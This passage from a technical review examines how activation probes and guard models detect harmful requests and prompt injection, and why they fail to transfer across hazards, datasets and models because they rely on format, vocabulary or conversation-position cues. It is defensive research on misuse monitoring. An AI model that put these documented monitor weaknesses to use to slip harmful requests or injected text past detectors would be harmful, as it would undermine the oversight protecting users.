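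They also did the reverse, freezing Llama Guard 3 and adding classifiers for agent threats. On their own benchmark of requests, F1 rose from 67.7 to 85.2. The true-positive rate rose from 53% to 94%, but precision fell from 95% to about 78%.

This method extends a detector without retraining the underlying model, but it isn't transfer in the sense of the detector working unchanged on new hazards. The new classifiers for agent threats each trained on thousands of labelled harmful examples, and the one for malicious code had nearly 148,000. The experiment shows that the frozen model's internal states already contained information about hazards that its original output had missed.

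The gain also depended heavily on the source of the test data. The same team's pipeline produced both the training examples and the benchmark of requests, although the team used different templates and removed near-duplicates. On a benchmark adapted from five public datasets, Llama Guard 3 improved only from 82.3 to 85.3. About two thirds of that benchmark is harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would score 80.5.

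Li and colleagues didn't design these classifiers to transfer between hazards. Each one's harmless training examples include the harmful examples of the other hazards, so a classifier for malicious code, for example, learns to ignore password theft. A system with a separate classifier for each hazard, which some developers run, has to add classifiers to cover more hazards. Adding them takes little computing time. Going from 5 classifiers to 50,000 raised the delay per request from 45 to 54 milliseconds. It is harder to obtain examples of a hazard that nobody has seen yet.

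### A test that could separate the hypotheses

None of these experiments both controls which hazards a detector trains on and prevents it from succeeding through shared style. A grid of training and test hazards could do both:

1. For each hazard, have at least two independent teams write harmful requests and harmless expert requests on the same topics.
2. Train a detector on one team's text about one hazard. Set its threshold so that it flags 1% of held-out harmless expert requests from the same team and hazard.
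3. Without changing the detector or the threshold, test it on every hazard, using text from the other team.
4. Do the same with a classifier that only counts words.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other hazards.

Harmless expert text matters in training as well as testing. If every harmful request in training is about chemistry and every harmless one is about cooking, a detector can do well by recognising chemistry. If the training data also includes harmless chemistry, the detector has to learn a narrower cue, which could be a general sign of planning or just the names of particular substances.

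The numbers in this grid are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests flagged, followed by the percentage of harmless expert requests flagged.

| Trained on | General markers: biology | General markers: chemistry | General markers: fraud | Vocabulary: biology | Vocabulary: chemistry | Vocabulary: fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 90 / 1 | 86 / 2 | 82 / 2 | 90 / 1 | 48 / 9 | 3 / 1 |
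| Chemistry | 85 / 2 | 90 / 1 | 81 / 2 | 45 / 8 | 90 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| Fraud | 80 / 3 | 82 / 2 | 90 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 90 / 1 |

When a detector is trained and tested on the same hazard, the two hypotheses predict the same result. The vocabulary detector also partly transfers between biology and chemistry, because they share laboratory terms. The decisive tests are therefore those where the detector is trained on fraud and tested on biology or chemistry, or the reverse.

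Some hazards are harder to detect than others, so it helps to compare each result with that of a detector trained on the tested hazard:

transferᵢⱼ = Jᵢⱼ / Jⱼⱼ

where i is the training hazard, j is the test hazard and J is Youden's J. From fraud to biology, the general-marker detector has a transfer of (80 − 3)/(90 − 1) ≈ 0.87, and the vocabulary detector has one of about 0.01. From biology to chemistry, the vocabulary detector still manages 0.44. A real detector would probably land somewhere in between, and the grid would show how far it leans each way for each pair of hazards.

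The words-only classifier helps test whether a detector's apparent transfer comes from shared vocabulary. If the classifier also catches 80% of biology requests after training on fraud, the two sets must share telltale words. These could be words about concealment, which would be a real general marker, or phrases that several writers picked up from the same instructions. Checking the words with the largest weights should usually reveal which explanation is right. Word counts don't capture length or layout, so a second baseline should use those features.

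Testing a detector on another team's text about the same hazard shows how much performance drops when only the source changes. That drop may be small. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), one change in the source of a probe's training data lowered its score on a version of AUROC from 0.926 to 0.897 for the same hazard. If so, a much larger drop between cybersecurity and fraud would be hard to explain by the change in source alone.

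Finally, anyone who runs the grid should also report each cell with the threshold reset for the new hazard. This shows whether the detector can no longer rank harmful items above harmless ones or only needs a new threshold. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested this on probes that judge pictures together with text, and found that they ranked items poorly on a new benchmark. With thresholds reset to aim for 5% false positives, the probes caught 6.4–14.4% of harmful items, and choosing thresholds with the test labels raised this to only 6.9–14.8%. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4–88.9%.

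None of the studies above covers the whole grid. Islam and Surdeanu removed topics but stayed within one dataset, McKenzie and colleagues changed the source but trained on every topic at once, and Kang and colleagues had no control over what their guard models had been trained on. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) is the closest in subject. Its data include 50,000 synthetic conversations labelled for whether the user wants help causing chemical harm, but also transcripts in which a model may be secretly working on a second task, which is misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by a user.

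The main expense in such a test would be the expert-written requests, because harmful and harmless ones have to match closely enough that neither topic nor style reveals the label. Training would take little computing, since four hazards would need only four detectors, and McKenzie and colleagues trained each of their probes in at most two hours on a single graphics processor.

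## Experiments that change the wording or the intent and hold the rest fixed

Researchers can learn more about what a detector relies on by editing prompts than by switching to a new dataset. They can replace the harmful part of a request and keep the wording around it, or keep the topic and change what the request asks for. If the detector's decisions depend on the wording or the topic instead of the harm, it has learned a surface cue.

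### Near-zero detection on unfamiliar prompts

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports several such experiments on activation probes. Each probe was a standard classifier, usually a support vector machine, that read a model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. It was trained on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones, and it classified held-out prompts from the same two sets with around 99% accuracy.

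Problems first appeared with other datasets. For this test, the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the share of prompts labelled correctly, as a range across seven models.

| Harmful training data | Held-out prompts from the training datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
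|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100.0% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whether they were or not. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught fewer harmful prompts than probes on the 8-billion-parameter one in all four comparisons.

### Questions and instructions

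These scores are far lower than those of Fomin's probe, which caught 42.8% of HarmBench and 90.8% of AdvBench when each was left out of training. A difference in format might explain the gap. ForbiddenQuestions consists of 390 questions, according to the documentation of PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems. The examples on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, begin with "How can I" or "Can you". Alpaca consists of instructions, as does AdvBench, and most of HarmBench's requests take the same form. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do very well in training and then miss nearly all of AdvBench and HarmBench.

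The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions can't simply be flagging questions, because Dolly also contains many questions and they flagged at most 11% of it. They may have learned a narrower cue, such as questions in the first person or questions about sensitive subjects.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, supports this explanation with results from training data in matching formats. Both classes were instructions, taken from AdvBench and Alpaca. AdvBench's prompts all end with a full stop and Alpaca's usually don't, so the final character alone separates the two datasets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the final punctuation, then computed a harmful direction from 100 prompts per class. Its mean AUROC was 0.982 across 12 small models, on a test set that included HarmBench and two other datasets absent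 from training. But the models, method and measure all differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the format may not be the only reason for the better result.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested how format affects another kind of probe, one meant to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. The probe classified 94.5% of real-use prompts as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format such as multiple choice. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect.

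Format is therefore a likely cause of the near-zero scores, but testing this directly would require rewriting AdvBench's instructions as questions and scoring them with the same probes. Wang and colleagues also report only accuracy at the probe's own threshold, so a new threshold alone might have improved the scores.

### Harmless content in a harmful sentence

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on words and short word sequences to test whether probes were any better than word counts. The classifiers' accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Prompts in these datasets are therefore easy to classify by vocabulary, but the probes may not have relied on it, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

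A more informative experiment used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, using the internal states of a small Gemma model, was 99.0% accurate before the swap and 24.4% accurate after it. Since all of the swapped prompts are harmless, the probe still flagged 75.6% of them. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the swapped prompts.

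That is strong evidence that the probes relied on something other than the harmful content, but the cue may be rather trivial. The swapped prompts presumably kept their punctuation, since Wang and colleagues don't mention removing it. A probe on the last token of an AdvBench prompt reads the model's hidden state at the full stop. Wang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sound or look like the original, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the resulting prompts are close to nonsense, and a model might process them much like the originals.

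GPT-4o then reworded the swapped prompts without changing their meaning, and the probes labelled 82.7% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing of harmful requests. However, these probes tend to label unfamiliar text as harmless, and rewording makes text less familiar. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would have been a useful control. If the probes had stopped flagging those too, their higher accuracy on the reworded prompts would be little evidence that they could recognise harmless content.

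Wang and colleagues also asked the models themselves whether prompts were malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, which suggests that they had information the probes didn't use. But word counts were also enough to separate the malicious prompts from the rest in these datasets. The models' answers on the swapped prompts would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report them.

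David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to give probes access to the model's own judgement. They appended an instruction to classify the user's message and read the model's internal state at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and on HarmBench it raised one probe's from 81 to 91. Asking for class "A" or "B", with no explanation of either, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the improvement didn't depend on naming the harm. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects real harmfulness.

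### Alarming words in harmless prompts

XSTest has 250 safe prompts in ten types, including homonyms, figurative language, definitions and historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). For example, the question about killing a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person, so a detector that reacts to "kill" will misclassify one of them.

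Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts, while Schwarz's flagged at most 1.2%. The gap is odd because both studies trained their probes on public collections of harmful and everyday prompts.

Format may again be part of the reason. XSTest consists mostly of questions, and Schwarz's harmful training examples were AdvBench instructions, so his probes could have treated the question form as a sign of harmlessness. Wang and colleagues don't specify the harmful training data for their XSTest result, but with a dataset like ForbiddenQuestions, the question form would instead be a sign of harm. The two studies also set their thresholds differently and read the internal states in different places. Schwarz's main experiment shows that a low false-positive rate on XSTest doesn't guarantee that a detector can handle alarming words elsewhere.

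### Matched pairs

In that experiment, Schwarz held the topic fixed and changed the requested action. Language models wrote candidate pairs, each with one harmful and one legitimate request framed similarly. He reviewed every pair by hand and kept 450, divided into four sets. For the main set of 70 pairs, he did the first review without knowing which request was meant to be harmful.

He then applied his probes to the pairs without changing anything, including the threshold. The broad test in the table below compares held-out AdvBench requests with XSTest's safe prompts.

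| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, 70 pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
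| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The Llama probe flagged every harmful request and all but one of the legitimate ones. Its accuracy was therefore 71 of 140, about the same as flagging everything. A developer who tested it only on harmful requests would miss this problem. The probe still gave the harmful request the higher score in 58 of the 70 pairs (83%), so it was clearly sensitive to the requested action.

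The other three sets gave similar results. AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the broad test, and the probes flagged between 46.5% and 100% of the legitimate requests. The broad test was probably too easy, because AdvBench's instructions differ from XSTest's questions in format as well as in harmfulness. So some of the drop may come from losing the format cue rather than the topic cue.

### How the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

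Suppose a probe's score depends mostly on the topic, and a harmful action adds one point. The probe's threshold is 8, and everyday requests score about 2.

| Topic | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 14 | 15 |
| Lock-picking | 11 | 12 |
| Phishing | 9 | 10 |

The probe separates harmful requests from everyday ones perfectly and ranks all three pairs correctly. But all six requests score above 8, so it flags them all.

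A higher threshold helps only a little. At 11.5, the probe catches the harmful malware and lock-picking requests, but it misses the harmful phishing request and still flags the harmless malware one. No threshold classifies more than four of the six requests correctly. Score differences between topics also lower the AUROC, which compares every harmful request with every harmless one, regardless of topic. The harmful request scores higher in six of the nine comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67, even though the probe correctly ranks the two requests within each topic.

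A deployed detector can't use the ranking within pairs, because it receives each request without a harmless counterpart. It needs one threshold that works across topics, or a way to estimate how much of the score comes from the topic.

To measure how much a new threshold would help, Schwarz chose thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, without changing the probes. The average of the two error rates (missed harmful requests and flagged harmless ones) fell from 49.3% to 32.9% for Llama and from 37.1% to 22.9% for the larger Qwen model. So the old threshold fit the new requests poorly, but much of the error remained because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlapped.

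He also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same internal states, and they made the opposite mistake of missing too many harmful requests. At thresholds set by the same rule as before, they caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs, while flagging at most 21.4% of the legitimate ones. Logistic regression improved the AUROC to between 0.799 and 0.893, so using the simple difference between averages was part of the problem. Still, none of the classifiers had both a high true-positive rate and a low false-positive rate at its original threshold.

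A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly, even when the topic stays the same, because AUROC counts every part of the ranking equally, while a developer who wants few false alarms flags only the highest-scoring prompts. Llorente-Saguer's two best methods had almost the same AUROC, 0.982 and 0.975, but caught 79.7% and 70.6% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A released guard model with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30%. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports that ordinary typos cut a probe's true-positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, although its AUROC fell by only about half a point.

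### What the probes learned besides words

Schwarz's results are better for activation probes than the false alarms alone suggest. On the 70 pairs, the probes had AUROCs of 0.701 to 0.860, and words-only classifiers trained on the same prompts did worse. The one that used words and word pairs scored 0.535, and one that used short sequences of characters scored 0.567, down from 0.987 on the broad test. The probes must therefore have picked up something that the words-only classifiers missed, but it needn't have been harmful intent. A language model's internal states also reflect which words are related, so a probe may respond to synonyms that weren't in its training prompts.

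Training on matched pairs made a much larger difference. Schwarz trained three kinds of classifier on the internal states of three models, using part of the 70 pairs, and tested them on the rest. Their AUROCs were between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average of the two error rates was between 3.6% and 11.4%. Without further training, they scored 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs. The internal states therefore contained enough information to separate the requests. The original training data did not require the probes to use that information, because recognising dangerous topics was enough to classify it correctly.

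But pairs have cues of their own. Text-only models trained on the pairs also did well, with AUROCs of 0.865 to 0.955 across the four sets. On the 70 pairs, Schwarz found no measurable gain from adding information from the internal states to a text-only model. Some of these cues may be legitimate. A request to analyse malware and a request to deploy it have to differ in at least one word, and "deploy" is a fair reason for suspicion. Others may reflect the habits of the language models that wrote the pairs, or of Schwarz, who approved them all. The good results on the other two sets don't rule this out, because he selected those pairs too.

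Schwarz used a separate language model to check his labels and pairs. Its labels matched his for 94.2% of the requests. It classified 92.9% of the pairs as being on the same topic but only 72.1% as similarly framed, so the pairs are less closely matched than the name implies. Excluding the pairs with disputed labels changed no AUROC by more than about 0.023, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the main result.

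Pairs may not be necessary if the training data is broad enough. Schwarz also built probes from about 3,000 hand-labelled requests in 43 categories, 19 of them harmless, using methods that account for normal variation in internal states. He set their thresholds on another 1,074 requests from the same collection. On the 70 pairs, these probes caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful requests and flagged 12.9% to 25.7% of the legitimate ones. On the other sets, they caught only 56.2% to 90.7% of the harmful requests but flagged 5.0% to 14.0% of the legitimate ones. These false-positive rates are far lower than the original probes', but the data, the method and the way of presenting prompts to the model all changed at once.

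### Injected text and changed rules

Prompt-injection probes fail similarly. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) compared each attack on an AI agent with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injected text. Across six models, a standard probe ranked attacks above their twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, but at its default threshold it flagged a median of 80% of the twins. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

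Kale and Vishwanath traced much of this to where attacks occur in the test conversations. A classifier that used only seven numbers, describing position in the conversation and the lengths of its parts, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the usual evaluation. After they added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, the probe flagged only 17% of the twins and 11% of the look-alikes in familiar applications.

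In new applications, the retrained probe still raised few false alarms, but it flagged 58% of attacks that lacked the usual formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. It separated those attacks from their clean twins better than the standard probe, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78, but its scores were lower overall, so the default threshold caught fewer of the attacks.

A single word can also affect defences against prompt injection. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding one token common in attacks to harmless text increased false refusals by up to 50%.

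Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, kept the text of a case fixed and changed the rule it might violate. In their example, a company has kept personal data for 400 days under a rule that requires deletion within 90. A guard model correctly flags the case, but it also flags the same text when the researchers remove the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

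This is unsurprising for guard models with a fixed list of harms, because they never receive the rule. But one guard model in the study does receive it and identified the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when a permissive clause replaced the original. Only models that reasoned step by step avoided this problem. Such insensitivity to the rule may help explain why giving guard models a biosecurity policy made so little difference in LatchBio's tests.

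Sadhu and colleagues' own activation probe also failed to follow the rule. Tested on one data source at a time after training on ten others, it had a mean AUROC of 0.728, the same as a classifier based on word counts. Its ranking was better than chance, but using a single threshold for all sources produced false-positive rates of 77% to 94%. They therefore recommend keeping the probe's direction and setting a new threshold for each domain.

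### Moving a probe to a successor model

Tsatsos held the prompts fixed and changed the model to which he applied the probe. This matters because developers replace models often, and retraining a probe for each one takes time. He trained probes on four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained as assistants. He then applied each probe to two successors of its base model, the developer's own chat model and a "distilled" reasoning model trained on answers written by a stronger model.

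The ranking stayed almost the same. On XSTest, the probe's AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models, and moving to a successor changed it by −0.011 to +0.027. This was a fairly demanding test of whether the probe relied on alarming words, because Tsatsos always held out a whole type of safe prompt together with the unsafe prompts that shared those words. The best text-only classifier scored 0.728. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts by other authors, the move changed the AUROC by −0.015 to +0.053.

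These results came from Llama and Qwen models and may not hold for others. When Llorente-Saguer moved a harmful direction from the base version of a small Gemma model to its chat version, the AUROC fell by 0.057, to 0.922. At a 1% false-positive rate, the transferred direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts, while one computed for the chat version caught 75.1%.

The change of dataset caused more trouble than the change of model in Tsatsos's study. OR-Bench contains prompts that sound harmful but are not, as well as toxic ones. The probes' AUROC on it was only 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for a text-only classifier, so most of their advantage over words disappeared for some of the models. At the default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged:

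- 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts
- 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful
- 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions

On the distilled models, the same probes' flag rate on harmless but alarming prompts rose to between 38% and 68%, even though the AUROC hardly changed. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of these prompts may be less harmless than their labels indicate.

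Tsatsos then replaced the default threshold with one set on XSTest. At that threshold, the probes caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because they gave the OR-Bench prompts lower scores. A developer who had checked a probe only on XSTest would have expected it to miss 10% of harmful prompts, but it would have missed 66% to 81% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

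## Whether language models represent harm in general or hazard by hazard

An activation probe can only detect what the monitored model's internal states contain. A probe trained on one hazard, such as malware, could in principle recognise another, such as poison, if the model has a single signal for harm. If the model has a separate signal for each hazard, the probe needs examples of each. Studies of model internals have found both general and hazard-specific signals, although part of the apparent general signal may come from how researchers chose their prompts.

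### Harm directions

Researchers look for these signals much as Schwarz built his probes, by subtracting averages of a model's internal states at a chosen layer and token. The *harm direction* for a category is

c = (mean state over harmful prompts) − (mean state over matched harmless prompts)

Prompts pooled from all categories give a general harm direction, g, in the same way. Projection then splits a category's direction into a shared part and a remainder:

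u = g / |g|

shared part = (c · u) u

remainder = c − (c · u) u

Here |g| is the length of g, so u points the same way as g but has length 1. The dot product c · u multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives how far c extends along u. The remainder is perpendicular to g.

This example uses two numbers, although real internal states contain thousands. If the general direction is (4, 3), its length is 5, so u = (0.8, 0.6).

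| Category | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Direction | Shared part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | (3, 1) | (8, 6) | (5, 5) | (5.6, 4.2) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Hate speech | (10, 5) | (11, 12) | (1, 7) | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |

The fraud direction extends 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 7 along u, with a remainder of length 1. The hate-speech direction has the same total length, but its shared part and its remainder are each 5 long. A detector that reads only the general direction would detect both kinds of harm, but its signal would be weaker for hate speech.

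The detector's threshold might still not transfer between hazards. Along u, the average harmless request about fraud scores 3 and the average harmful one scores 10. For hate speech, the averages are 11 and 16. A threshold of 6.5, halfway between the fraud averages, would flag the average harmless request about hate speech. Raising it to 13.5, halfway between the hate speech averages, would miss the average harmful request about fraud.

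### What remains without the shared part

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, applied this split to three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used 100 matched pairs for each of the 11 harm categories in the CatQA dataset. In one pair, the user wants a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, for illegal cannabis in one version and heirloom tomatoes in the other. They derived the general direction from another 100 pairs, spread about evenly over the categories.

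They then tested the remainders by *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's internal states while it processes text. The model processed a harmless instruction, followed by the question of whether the instruction could cause harm. If a remainder contains only the category's topic, adding it shouldn't change the answer from "No" to "Certainly".

The remainders often had this effect for some categories. In all three models, the effects were largest for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence, and smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations. The remainders for the other five categories, which include malware, fraud and economic harm, had little or no effect. The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

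In malware and fraud, the shared part may carry most of the harm signal and the remainder mostly the topic, which would be encouraging for misuse detectors. But the result could reflect the categories more than how the models represent harm, because the topic matters more in some categories than in others. For example, a trace of pornography can make a harmless instruction objectionable in a way that a trace of computing can't.

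The experiment also doesn't show how large each remainder was, because Park and colleagues rescaled them all to the same length before adding them. The general direction came from all 11 categories, so the experiment doesn't show how well a direction built from ten would detect the eleventh. CatQA has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons.

Adding a remainder at one layer usually made the internal states in later layers more similar to the general direction there. Adding random directions that were also perpendicular to the general one had a weaker effect. The models therefore seem to turn some hazard-specific information into a general signal as they process a prompt. If so, a probe on a later layer might transfer better, but the study did not test this.

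### Fifty-five categories and one direction

The idea that different hazards share a large part of their representation comes from Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a linear probe on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B for each of CatQA's 55 harm subcategories, from racial hate to employment scams. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probes' weight vectors.

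That is weaker evidence for a general harm signal than it looks, because each probe compared ten harmful prompts with ten everyday ones from Alpaca, and this common baseline can create a shared direction by itself. Suppose that the 55 category averages and the Alpaca average all lie equally far from a common centre, in mutually perpendicular directions, so that no two categories have anything in common. Subtracting the Alpaca average from each category average gives 55 vectors, and a single direction still accounts for 51% of their combined squared length. If the Alpaca average is just over four times as far from the centre as the others, the figure rises to 95%. Probe weights aren't exactly differences of averages, but the same problem applies. The matched pairs of Park and colleagues largely avoid it, because each category has its own harmless prompts.

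Tests on other data also suggest that the probes learned something narrower than harm. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out examples, but when Shah and colleagues combined them into one detector and tested it on HarmBench and school maths problems, it averaged 65%. Guessing would give 50%, and maths problems should be easy to tell from harmful requests. The words that scored highest on individual probes included "terrorism" and "hacked", but also "say", "top" and "Halifax".

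### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe trained to tell the two kinds of request apart may be detecting the signal that makes the model refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the exceptions, harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

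The result depended on the token position. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's internal states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. At the end of the full prompt, after the closing markers added by the chat format, they grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

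Steering also separated the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues devised a question about whether an instruction could cause harm, which Park and colleagues later adapted. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which here means that the request is harmless. The refusal direction apparently pushes the model towards words of refusal, regardless of what they mean in context.

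Harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. A probe that detects refusal could therefore seem to transfer well across hazards without detecting harm. It would then miss the harmful requests that the model accepts, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. On harmful prompts that had persuaded Qwen 2 to comply, a detector built on the harmfulness signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

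Park and colleagues' steering results also suggest that the signals for harmfulness and refusal are separate. In Qwen, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by only 5.1 points, but led to refusals of 7.1%. However, they computed their directions only from pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so the directions may contain some refusal signal. Reading the model's state at the end of the instruction reduces that risk.

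Refusal may not be a single signal either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals and responses to incomplete requests.

### How the signal grows through the layers

A language model revises its internal states layer by layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) computed a separate harm direction for each layer and measured its cosine similarity with the model's state at the last token. Each direction is the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless prompts, adjusted for how much the prompts vary within each class. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity for harmful prompts was near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily to 0.4 or more at the end. For harmless prompts, it stayed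 near zero throughout.

On average, the signal first passed a fixed threshold at layer 9.1 for violence, 11.3 for cyberattacks and 19.4 for social stereotypes. A probe on layer 12 might therefore be well placed for violence but too early for stereotypes. The late signal for stereotypes could also mean, as Mohammad and Bayazıt interpret it, that a single direction for all kinds of harm fits stereotypes badly.

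The signal started earliest for jailbreaks, at layer 7.4, compared with 14.2 for direct harmful requests. It may be a response to format, since many jailbreaks have a recognisable one and, according to the paper, early layers mainly process surface form. This is simpler than the paper's explanation, which attributes the steady rise in the signal to jailbreaks concealing their intent and revealing it gradually. If that were the main reason, the signal should start later than for direct requests.

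A classifier based on the shape of this rise had an average F1 of 86.3 on eight datasets, compared with 84.7 using the last layer alone. Replacing the harm directions with random ones still gave 77.2, so much of the performance didn't depend on finding a harm direction. Performance also varied with the training data. F1 on HarmBench was 97.6 when the classifier trained on WildGuardMix, but 84.9 when it trained only on Aegis.

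The direction does affect the model's behaviour. Removing it at the layer where the signal rose fastest cut Llama's refusals on a set of jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61.0%, while removing it at an early or late layer had much less effect. But this experiment doesn't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal, especially since the directions come from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

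### Whether methods built on one hazard worked on others

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested transfer between hazards more directly, though for methods that control a model's answers rather than detect misuse. They built each method from pairs of safe and unsafe responses about one hazard, then counted how often the model complied with harmful requests about others. The physical-harm test included chemical and biological requests. All the test prompts contained instructions meant to discourage refusal.

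Three of the methods were:

- *Mean-difference steering* adds the difference between the average states for safe and unsafe responses.
- *Flow steering* uses a small neural network to move internal states from unsafe towards safe ones.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) doesn't use internal states directly. It trains the model itself to prefer the safe responses.

The rates of harmful compliance for Llama 3.1 8B were:

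| Method | Tested on | Unmodified model | Built on cybercrime | Built on physical harm | Built on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Cybercrime | 61.2% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Mean difference | Physical harm | 40.0% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Flow | Cybercrime | 61.2% | 46.8% | 47.8% | 60.2% |
| Flow | Physical harm | 40.0% | 29.8% | 28.4% | 36.9% |
| DPO | Cybercrime | 61.2% | 42.3% | 24.9% | 35.8% |
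| DPO | Physical harm | 40.0% | 21.8% | 15.6% | 16.0% |

Mean-difference steering barely worked even on the hazard it was built for, so we can't learn much from it about transfer. Steering along a linear probe's direction had similarly small effects. Flow steering transferred almost fully between cybercrime and physical harm, but a version built on toxicity had almost no effect on cybercrime. Flow steering was also unreliable across models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the version built on cybercrime increased compliance with cybercrime requests from 37.3% to 42.8%.

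DPO transferred best. In Llama, training on physical harm reduced compliance with cybercrime requests more than training on cybercrime did, perhaps because there were only 787 cybercrime pairs and 1,500 for physical harm. Each test set had only 67 to 75 prompts, so small differences are weak evidence. Training a model to refuse one kind of request may also simply make it more likely to refuse others, so better control across hazards doesn't require a general representation of harm.

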